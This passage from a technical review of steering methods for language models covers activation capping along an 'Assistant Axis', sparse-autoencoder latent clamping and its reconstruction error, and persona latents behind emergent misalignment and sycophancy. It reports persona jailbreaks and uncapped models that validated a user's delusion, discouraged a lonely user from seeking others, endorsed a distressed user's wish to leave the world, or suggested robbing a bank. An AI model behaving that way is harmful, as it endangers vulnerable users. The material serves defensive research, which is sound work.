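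Lu and colleagues compared every combination of threshold and layer range on the jailbreaks and the four benchmarks, picked the best, and reported its scores on the same tests. This usually makes the chosen combination look a little better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. But luck cannot account for much of the drop in harmful answers, which was many times larger than the standard error, about 1.4 percentage points for a rate of 30% measured on 1,100 prompts.

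The claim of no lost ability is less secure, since a chance gain of a point or two could hide a small real loss. The researchers ranked the settings by the sum of their changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could also offset a loss on another. Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret because switching the software used to run the models lowered them by 2–3%. The evidence rules out a large loss on these four tasks, but not a small one.

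A bigger uncertainty is whether the benefit extends to other attacks. All 1,100 prompts work by giving the model a persona, and the axis was built to separate the assistant from other personas, so the floor was very likely to help. A jailbreak that hides a request in a cipher, or breaks it into harmless-looking steps, might never push the projection below the floor, in which case the floor would have no effect.

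The choice of direction mattered. Lu and colleagues repeated the whole search with the first principal component in place of the axis, and capping along it reduced harmful answers less in both Qwen and Llama. Setting a floor at the right layers is therefore not enough to get the full benefit, even along a direction quite similar to the axis.

### Drift in long conversations

A model's persona can also drift during conversation without a jailbreak or any other deliberate attempt to change it. To study this, Lu and colleagues had three other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about the user's emotional troubles, and philosophical discussions about AI. The tested model had no system prompt. After each turn, the researchers projected the tested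 model's mean activation onto the axis.

The projection stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. It fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users, though Llama drifted more in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones.

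Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message alone predicts much of where the model's next answer lies on the axis, which suggests that "drift" is not simply a slow slide away from the starting point. They turned about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits went with high projections, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature went with low ones.

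The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message. If so, the model drifts during a conversation largely because the user's messages change, and a practical question could bring it back. The analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation, because each user message was a response to what came before. For example, if a user has spent ten turns drawing out a model's supposed feelings, their next message will reflect those turns.

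Later work complicates the reassuring result for coding. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They paused one representative session at various points and asked 23 models an unrelated personal question, such as their favourite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. The gap was often there at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily as the session got longer.

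This does not directly contradict the earlier finding. Ding and colleagues scored answers after changing the subject, whereas Lu and colleagues tracked the model's activations while it was still helping with code. A coding history could make a model more likely to slip once the topic changes, even if its projection stays high during the coding itself. But the answers differed between the real session and the filler, even though the latest message was the same, so the history of a conversation must matter too.

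Drift is a safety concern only if it leads to worse behaviour, so Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen with two-turn conversations. The first turn asked the model to play one of the 275 roles and answer an innocent question, and the second made a harmful request. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Qwen very rarely gave harmful answers when it was near the assistant end. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

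### The same conversations with a floor

Lu and colleagues then reran four problematic conversations with the same user messages, applying activation capping at every token. They used the settings they had chosen on the jailbreaks and benchmarks.

In one conversation with Qwen, the user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. The uncapped model hedged at first but ended up calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even after the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped model kept hedging and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, a lonely user confided in Qwen. The uncapped model promised to be with them forever and never urged them to talk to anyone else, while the capped model still offered support but suggested contact with other people. In a third, a simulated user in emotional distress talked to Llama. The uncapped model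 endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model treated the messages as signs of a serious problem.

The remaining conversation began with a jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. The projection fell at once, and the uncapped model gave unethical advice. Later the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection returned to the assistant's range. When the user then asked for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts. With the floor in place, the projection did not drop at the start, and the model refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

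Lu and colleagues measured the projection at the middle layer, which in Qwen comes well before layers 46–53, where the floor acts. A high reading at the capped layers would prove nothing, because the floor guarantees it. The edit can affect earlier layers only through the words the model writes, which the model then reads as part of the conversation. The higher reading at the middle layer therefore suggests that the capped model's own answers helped to keep it in the assistant's range.

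These four conversations are only examples, and the researchers selected them because the uncapped model had behaved badly. Keeping the user messages fixed makes the comparison clean but artificial, since someone who received the capped model's more careful answers might have calmed down or pushed harder. Lu and colleagues also used these conversations to confirm their choice of settings, so the replays are not a fully independent test of that choice.

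### What the floor keeps steady

In the inside-information conversation, capped Qwen still played the broker but no longer gave the harmful advice. Most people would say that the model's persona had changed as the jailbreak intended, although its projection had stayed at or above the floor. The floor preserved a tendency to behave acceptably in character, which is arguably more useful than a refusal to play any character, but is different from holding the persona itself constant.

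Two characters, such as the angel and the demon, can have the same projection and behave very differently, because a single number cannot capture everything about a character. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the variation among their role vectors. They also doubt that a single direction fully represents the assistant. A floor along the axis does not restrict activations in the directions perpendicular to it.

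A floor does not stop a model from becoming excessively assistant-like, so keeping an ordinary trait at a moderate level would also require a cap. The tests measured harmful answers and benchmark performance, but none scored a trait such as warmth or flattery from 0 to 100 with and without the floor. There is good evidence that the floor prevents some bad behaviour, but this work did not test whether it makes such traits vary less from one conversation to the next.

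The results also come from models that were already well behind the frontier in January 2026. They do not cover extended reasoning, because the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode and the other two models have none. Capping may also be less effective on models whose character has been altered by further training. The Manifund grant application *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models* describes preliminary tests in which the published Qwen settings did not reliably correct versions of the model that the applicants had fine-tuned to misbehave. The applicants warn against reading much into this, because they had not recomputed the axis or the thresholds for the altered models.

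## Does the SAE's reconstruction error spill into the model's behaviour?

Activation capping edits the residual stream directly, so it produces no reconstruction error. Latent clamping goes through an SAE, and the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained. The last step of Templeton and colleagues' procedure adds this error back, so it cancels out exactly and the model loses nothing. The error directly affects behaviour only when a researcher skips that step, and the damage would then go well beyond the target trait. The error also has an indirect effect that adding it back cannot fix, because part of a trait may lie in the error, and clamping a latent to zero leaves that part in place.

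### Why the error cancels

The edited activation is the clamped reconstruction plus the old error. Written out in full, it is

$$h' = \underbrace{b_{\mathrm{dec}} + c\,d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(h)\,d_j}_{\text{clamped reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{h - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{j} f_j(h)\,d_j}_{\text{error}}.$$

The constant vector appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every latent except $i$. What remains is

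$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\,d_i.$$

The quality of the reconstruction has dropped out of the formula. An SAE that explained 20% of the variance and one that explained 99% would make the same edit, provided they agreed on $d_i$ and $f_i(h)$. A program could even skip the reconstruction, compute the one activation $f_i(h)$ and add the right multiple of $d_i$. (In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, it would still have to compute the others to see whether latent $i$ makes the cut.)

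Projection clamping has almost the same form:

$$h' = h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Both edits move the activation along a single direction. They differ only in where that direction comes from and what they subtract from $c$. Latent clamping subtracts the encoder's output, while projection clamping subtracts the activation's projection onto the direction. Clamping the latent and clamping the projection onto $d_i$ would be identical if $w_i$ and $d_i$ were the same unit vector, the encoder's bias were zero and its output were positive.

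It makes sense for $w_i$ and $d_i$ to differ. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator, and the best detector for a signal need not look like the signal. In the earlier two-dimensional example, formality had the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and politeness had $(0,\ 1)$. A purely polite activation $(0,\ 1)$ has a projection of 0.8 onto formality, so a plain projection would count it as fairly formal. An encoder vector of about $(1.67,\ 0)$ gives 1 for the formality direction and 0 for the politeness direction. If training has found the right vector, an encoder can therefore discount overlapping concepts, which a projection cannot do.

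Fixing the latent does not fix the projection, however. If $d_i$ has length 1, the projection onto it after the clamp is

$$d_i \cdot h' = c + d_i \cdot \Big(b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(h)\,d_j + e\Big).$$

The part in brackets is everything in the activation apart from latent $i$. It varies from token to token, so the projection varies even when the latent's activation is constant.

### A worked example

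For example, an SAE with no constant vector might reconstruct the activation $h = (3,\ 1,\ 2)$ from two active latents. Latent 1 has decoder direction $d_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and an activation of 2. Latent 2 has decoder direction $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and an activation of 1. The reconstruction is $(2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 2)$.

| Edit | New activation | Projection onto $d_1$ | Projection onto $d_2$ |
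|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(3,\ 1,\ 2)$ | 3 | 2.6 |
| Latent 1 clamped to 5, error restored | $(6,\ 1,\ 2)$ | 6 | 4.4 |
| Latent 1 clamped to 5, error dropped | $(5.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Projection onto $d_1$ clamped to 5 | $(5,\ 1,\ 2)$ | 5 | 3.8 |
| Nothing clamped, error dropped | $(2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ | 2.6 | 2.2 |

With the error restored, the clamp adds only $3d_1$. The projection onto $d_1$ ends at 6 instead of 5 because latent 2 contributes 0.6 and the error contributes 0.4.

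A contribution like that 0.4 can come from the way SAEs are trained. The penalty on active latents pushes each activation slightly below the latent's true strength, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is active, with true strength $a$ and a decoder direction of length 1. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest when the activation $z$ is $a - \lambda/2$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) states this result as a lemma. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, a latent of strength 2.4 gets an activation of 2, and the other 0.4 goes into the error. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs. It hardly matters for a clamp at ten times the latent's maximum, but it could matter when holding a trait at a moderate level.

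The projection onto $d_2$ rises by 1.8, although latent 2 was not edited. This rise is the overlap between the two directions, $0.6$, multiplied by the 3 units of the edit. Projection clamping raises it by only 1.2 because it adds 2 units instead of 3. The spill per unit is the same for both methods, so neither the SAE's error nor its encoder causes it.

Dropping the reconstruction error removes a vector of length 2.05 from an activation of length 3.74. The bottom row of the table shows the same loss without steering. The third coordinate goes to zero because neither latent can write to it, so later layers lose any information it carried.

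### When researchers drop the error

With the error dropped, the edit becomes

$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\,d_i - e.$$

The last term does not depend on which latent the researcher clamps or on the value of $c$. A run with the SAE in place and nothing clamped therefore isolates the immediate damage. A study that drops the error and compares the clamped model only with the original model also attributes this damage to the latent.

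The most obvious way to use an SAE is to replace the activation with the SAE's output, so it is easy to drop the reconstruction error. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) defines clamping this way in its appendix and treats adding the error back as optional, but the main experiments did add it back. They used a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 of them active per token, after the sixth layer of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Clamping a latent for refusal made the model worse at unrelated tests, and a missing error cannot have been the cause because it was added back.

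In the worst case, the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet left 35% of the variance unexplained, which would make the root-mean-square length of its error $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ times the activations' typical distance from their mean. Dropping the error would then have shifted the activations on every token, typically by more than half that distance.

Another common score, the percentage of loss recovered, can make a reconstruction look better than it is. It compares the model's prediction loss using the reconstruction to its loss with the activation deleted. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the reconstruction and would rise to 13 with no activation. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, even though one extra point of loss would make a language model much worse.

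### Is the error worse than random noise?

The effect of a reconstruction error depends on its direction as well as its length. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, moved the same activations the same distance in random directions. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because SAE training minimises the length of the error, yet errors of equal length had very different effects.

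A random direction may be too weak a baseline, because real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) therefore reran the test with more realistic directions. One baseline was the difference between two real activations from other text. Another was the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Neither difference included the activation being edited, because subtracting it has a large effect of its own and had distorted an earlier baseline.

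Against these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, reconstruction errors had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Their result corrects the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length, but the errors still disturb the model about as much as the new baselines do, which is more than random noise does.

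Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation itself. Their error vectors tend to be long but have little effect on the output. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched these vectors, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end SAEs might therefore be the better choice for anyone who has to drop the error. They are less attractive for steering. At similar sparsity, the decoder directions of the plain end-to-end version had the weakest effect on the output of the three types tested, possibly because those directions are spread more evenly through the space.

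Dropping the error may also change how the model responds to the clamp. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where a small push in any direction barely changes the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from latents lack these plateaus, even when the latents have realistic statistics. An activation with its error dropped is also just a sum of latents and a constant. If it also lacks a plateau, a moderate clamp could have a larger or less predictable effect than it would on the original activation, and subtracting the control run would not fully correct for this.

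### Does the error carry information?

Leaving out an SAE's reconstruction error could harm predictions either by moving the activation somewhere unfamiliar to the model or by removing information the model needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post by an AI Safety Camp team, investigated this in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The team identified the latents and errors that mattered most for the choice, then replaced the errors with their averages over many prompts. This wrecked performance for residual-stream SAEs but did much less damage for SAEs trained on the outputs of individual layer components.

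The team hypothesises that the errors carry intermediate steps of a computation that the model spreads over several layers, so no single layer's SAE has a latent for them. One commenter suggested instead that later layers fail because removing the errors gives them an input unlike any they normally receive. The team replied that copying only the errors from a prompt with the other verb form made that form more likely. Errors that only kept the activation realistic should not have this effect, so the errors probably carry information about the sentence.

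These results are preliminary and come from one grammatical task. The experiment also averaged errors at many layers, but latent clamping normally runs one SAE at one layer, so dropping a single error should do less harm than the collapse suggests. Still, the results give a further reason to restore the error, because it may hold something the model is using.

### Would a better SAE remove the problem?

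Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. A linear map from an activation to its error explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs also tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly as smaller ones did.

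Shrinkage alone does not explain this. Newer designs such as TopK suffer less from shrinkage, but Gemma Scope's reconstructions are still about 10% too short. If a reconstruction were just a shorter copy of the activation, its error would be proportional to the activation. The predicted error would then point in almost the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, which are sets of directions that the model uses together.

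The part of the error that the linear map could not predict may be harder to eliminate. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues examined, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents per token stayed the same. At other layers it shrank somewhat. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. These left 59% of the variance unexplained for the unpredictable part and 54% for the predictable part. Searching for better latent activations while keeping the dictionary fixed reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but had almost no effect on the unpredictable part.

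When Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction and left the other out, each part, including the unpredictable one, affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. If the size of the unpredictable part really does level off as dictionaries grow, larger dictionaries will reduce the effect of dropping the error on loss but never eliminate it.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a clean edit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs, with very different decoder directions, can perfectly reconstruct activations that all lie along one direction. Suppose the activation is $(1.2,\ 0)$ and the SAE reconstructs it with zero error as $(0.6,\ 0.8) + (0.6,\ -0.8)$, with both latents active at 1. Clamping the first latent to zero leaves $(0.6,\ -0.8)$, which halves the original component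 and adds an unwanted component of −0.8 along the second axis. This unwanted component grows without limit as the two decoder directions get closer to being opposite.

In practice too, reconstruction quality is a poor predictor of how latents behave under intervention. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same site in Google's Gemma 3 1B, testing how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. On simple copying, subject–verb agreement and another grammatical task, the share of variance that the SAE left unexplained barely correlated (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the predictions got the sign of the combined effect wrong. A direct measure of how badly the separate effects added up correlated more strongly with these errors (0.27 to 0.43). This is one site in a small model, but anyone choosing an SAE for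 steering should probably compare candidates by clamping their latents rather than by reconstruction error.

### What happens after the edited layer

The cancellation holds only at the edited layer. Later layers take the new activation as input, and the extra multiple of $d_i$ can change how they process the rest of it, including the restored error.

Part of this comes from normalisation. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer component uses it. In the worked example, the clamp with the error restored leaves the third coordinate at 2 but lengthens the activation from 3.74 to 6.40. After rescaling, the third coordinate falls from 53% of the total length to 31%, so later layers receive the whole error, but about 40% weaker. A very strong clamp could make the rest of the activation very small in this way, which may contribute to the gibberish at extreme values.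 Projection clamping has the same problem when it adds an equally long vector.

Later layers also react to the edit itself. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small edits. If the edit adds $s\,d_i$, the activation $u_j$ of a latent $j$ at a later layer changes by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx s\,(g_j \cdot d_i),$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of that latent to a small change in each coordinate of the edited activation. The edit spills into every later latent whose gradient overlaps with $d_i$. Duan added the decoder directions of 300 latents in each of four models, without replacing any activation with a reconstruction, and still measured changes in unrelated latents. These side effects cannot have come from a dropped error.

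For a clamp, $s$ is $c - f_i(h)$, which is negative wherever the latent already exceeds the target, so the side effects change sign there too. Duan used addition to avoid this. Clamping a projection to a fixed value causes the same sign change, whereas a floor or a cap pushes in only one direction.

### Why a trait can survive a clamp at zero

Someone who wants to remove a trait may clamp its latent to zero. With the error restored, this subtracts $f_i(h)\,d_i$ and nothing more. Suppose that the trait really corresponds to a direction $v$. The activation's projection onto it is

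$$v \cdot h = v \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(h)\,(v \cdot d_j) + v \cdot e,$$

and the clamp removes one term of the sum.

In the worked example, let the trait direction be $v = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$. The activation $(3,\ 1,\ 2)$ has a projection of 3.4 onto $v$, to which latent 1 contributes 1.2, latent 2 contributes 0.36 and the error contributes 1.84. Clamping latent 1 to zero lowers the projection to 2.2. Clamping both latents to zero still leaves the error's 1.84, more than half of the original value. Projection clamping at zero would remove this remainder too.

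A trait could end up outside its latent for several reasons. A dictionary may have no latent for it, as with the London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that other latents can still represent such a concept jointly. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. If a trait is represented this way, clamping any one of its latents leaves the others active.

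Sparsity can push part of a trait into the SAE's reconstruction error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that a sparse code keeps a signal concentrated in one direction but loses most of a signal spread evenly over many. For example, a signal with equal strength along 100 orthogonal dictionary directions loses 90% of its squared length if the SAE can use only 10 latents. The theorem is about variation that spreads in every direction, so it would not apply to a trait that always takes the same form, because an SAE could learn a single latent for that trait. It is more relevant to a trait such as sycophancy if the model represents praising a poem quite differently from backing down in an argument about dates.

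The error can therefore make a latent seem either less or more important to a trait than it is. If researchers restore the error, the trait may survive the clamp, and they may conclude that the latent has little to do with it when the rest of the trait lies outside that latent. If they drop the error, the trait may weaken partly because some of it was in the error, and they may attribute the whole change to the latent. The run with the error dropped and nothing clamped would help reveal the second mistake.

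Projection clamping at zero avoids the leftover, but it can remove too much. Suppose $d_1$ is the direction of the trait and latent 2 represents a separate concept that overlaps with it. Clamping latent 1 to zero gives $(1,\ 1,\ 2)$ and lowers the projection onto $d_2$ from 2.6 to 1.4. Projection clamping gives $(0,\ 1,\ 2)$ and lowers it to 0.8, because it treats latent 2's contribution of 0.6 along $d_1$ as part of the trait. If that contribution is part of the trait, projection clamping is right to remove it and latent clamping removes too little. If it belongs only to the other concept, the SAE's encoder has made a useful distinction that projection misses.

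## Is a persona trait one latent, several latents or one direction?

Whether clamping or bounding removes the right amount depends on how the model represents the trait. Clamping suits a trait that has its own latent, and bounding suits a trait that always appears along the same direction. The traits that researchers have examined closely fit neither description well. A single latent can change a trait's score a lot, but other latents change it too, in different ways. A contrastive vector usually covers more of the trait than a single latent does, but it also covers things that are not part of the trait.

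### How a dictionary divides a broad concept

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, which is called feature splitting. For example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet became eleven in the largest. The narrow latents have decoder directions close to that of the broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L".

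Splitting means that no dictionary size is the right one for a trait. A small dictionary might have one latent for warmth, while a large one might have separate latents for reassurance, endearments and sympathy after bad news. Clamping only the sympathy latent could make a model kinder to people who have had bad news without making it friendlier to anyone else. For everyday traits, splitting is probably a bigger problem than a missing latent. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept is more likely to have its own latent if it appears more often in the training text, and warmth and flattery must appear very often.

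Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but stays at zero on "short". A second latent, which responds to the word "short", is active instead, and its decoder direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. After the researchers removed the component, deleting the "short" latent no longer had much effect on whether the model could identify the word's first letter.

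The penalty on active latents causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, each present at a strength of 1. Two separate latents reconstruct this activation perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$ under the loss that Templeton and colleagues used. One latent whose decoder direction is the sum of the two also reconstructs it perfectly, but its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged latent, and results in the general "starts with S" latent staying inactive whenever the merged one is active.

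Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another. Absorption also appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones, so using a larger dictionary does not fix it.

Their evidence is about spelling, but a trait and its special cases form the same kind of hierarchy, since flattering a poet is always flattery. Suppose flattery has the direction $(1,\ 0)$ and talk about poems has the direction $(0,\ 1)$. Suppose also that a latent for praising poems, with decoder direction $(1,\ 1)$, has absorbed the flattery in cases where the model praises a poem.

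| | Flattery about something else | Flattery about a poem |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| General flattery latent | 1 | 0 |
| After clamping that latent to 0 | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| After clamping that latent to 2 | $(2,\ 0)$ | $(3,\ 1)$ |

Clamping at zero has no effect on the flattery in the poem, and clamping at 2 overshoots the intended level. Projection clamping along $(1,\ 0)$ would set the flattery to the intended level in both cases, because it measures the flattery in the activation directly, regardless of which latent the SAE assigns it to.

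### OpenAI's persona latents

The most detailed search for persona latents came out of work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects too. A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned models. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each latent's decoder direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with at most 10% of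 answers incoherent.

The strongest latent was the tenth in the ranking, named the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. The rise was already visible when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

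One latent was therefore enough to produce misalignment, but it did not account for all of it. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, and their directions are related but not identical. Adding the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of bad behaviour that any single latent produced.

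OpenAI's follow-up post from December 2025, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. Many of the most useful ones concern giving advice or answering questions. The latent that had fallen furthest, which the post calls the "assistant persona" latent, is most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other latent that reduced misalignment also made the answers less coherent.

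This was a strong push, with an added vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. Subtracting the assistant latent made answers creative and whimsical, somewhat like the theatrical prose Lu and colleagues got when they pushed models away from the assistant end of their axis. Without any labels, the SAE may have learned a direction close to the Assistant Axis, which was found by contrasting activations, but nobody has compared the two directions in one model.

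Many of the latents that were best at restoring good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour when subtracted. Steering the toxic and sarcastic latents could do either. OpenAI concludes that the first kind protects against misalignment and the second kind drives it. If so, misalignment can be controlled in at least two ways, by setting a floor for the assistant latent and a cap for the toxic one. Both of OpenAI's studies steered by addition, so they did not test floors or caps.

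### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They picked 25 to 39 promising latents per model based on descriptions of what each latent responds to, then added each latent's decoder direction at various strengths. A language model judged 240 answers per condition. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

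| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Best single latent | Worst result from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

In three of the four models, the best latent caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on bad data did. These results are best cases, because the researchers chose the latent and its strength using the same score they report. But luck doesn't explain them, because latents drawn at random from those that had shifted most caused coherent misalignment in an average of 0.2% of responses or less, even at their best strengths, in the three models where this was tested.

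On the same prompt, the three strongest latents in Gemma 2 produced different personas, as in GPT-4o. One was a would-be world ruler, one a moralist about gender roles and one a political agitator. A judge that scores only "misalignment" would count all three as the same trait.

The latents that were best at causing misalignment were not reliably the best at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct the misaligned models across all three kinds of bad training data. Some latents with no obvious connection to evil did better. Adding one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25% in a version of Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice, which shows that a latent can control the score for a trait without representing the trait. Holding a trait steady therefore requires an intervention tested for both raising and lowering it.

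### Sycophancy is more than one direction

A contrastive vector avoids having to choose between latents, but it assumes that the trait has one direction. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for sycophancy in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They built separate vectors for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple sums and facts, keeping only questions the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

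In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false agreement and true agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Adding the false-agreement vector from about layer 20 onwards made the model agree with more false claims but had little effect on praise or true agreement. The other two vectors were similarly selective. The pattern also held in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

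The effect of capping a "sycophancy" direction therefore depends on which behaviours were in the examples used to find it and on the layer where the cap is applied. At an early layer, a cap on agreement with false claims would restrict agreement with true claims almost as much. The main experiments used short, artificial exchanges, but the researchers also found the behaviours separable in free-form conversations of several turns.

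Even agreement with false claims may have more than one cause. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. A stated opinion affects the answer through one set of heads, while a bare "Are you sure?" works through another set, which suppresses the model's original correct answer. Both sets write to the residual stream, so they could still move the activation along a shared direction. If they do not, a vector built from prompts that state an opinion could fail when the user only expresses doubt.

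### What is inside a persona vector?

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) made contrastive vectors easy to produce for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Its pipeline needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and then takes the usual difference between two means. This makes it more useful to know what else such a vector contains. The obvious way to find out is to feed the vector to an SAE and see which latents activate.

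That method can give a badly wrong answer, for two reasons that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. They gave an SAE a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The five most active latents included one at 95.0 and another at 36.3. They then gave the SAE a vector of zeros, which represents nothing. The same two latents were the most active, at 89.1 and 35.9, and four of the top five were the same as for the corrigibility vector.

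The encoder's biases explain this. A contrastive vector $v$ is much shorter than a normal activation, so the bias $b_i$ outweighs $w_i \cdot v$. Scaling up the vector to a normal length does not help, because all real activations share a large default component, and the SAE learns biases that offset it. Subtracting one mean from another removes this component from the vector, but the encoder still applies the biases. The vector therefore lies outside the range of inputs the SAE was trained on, at any length.

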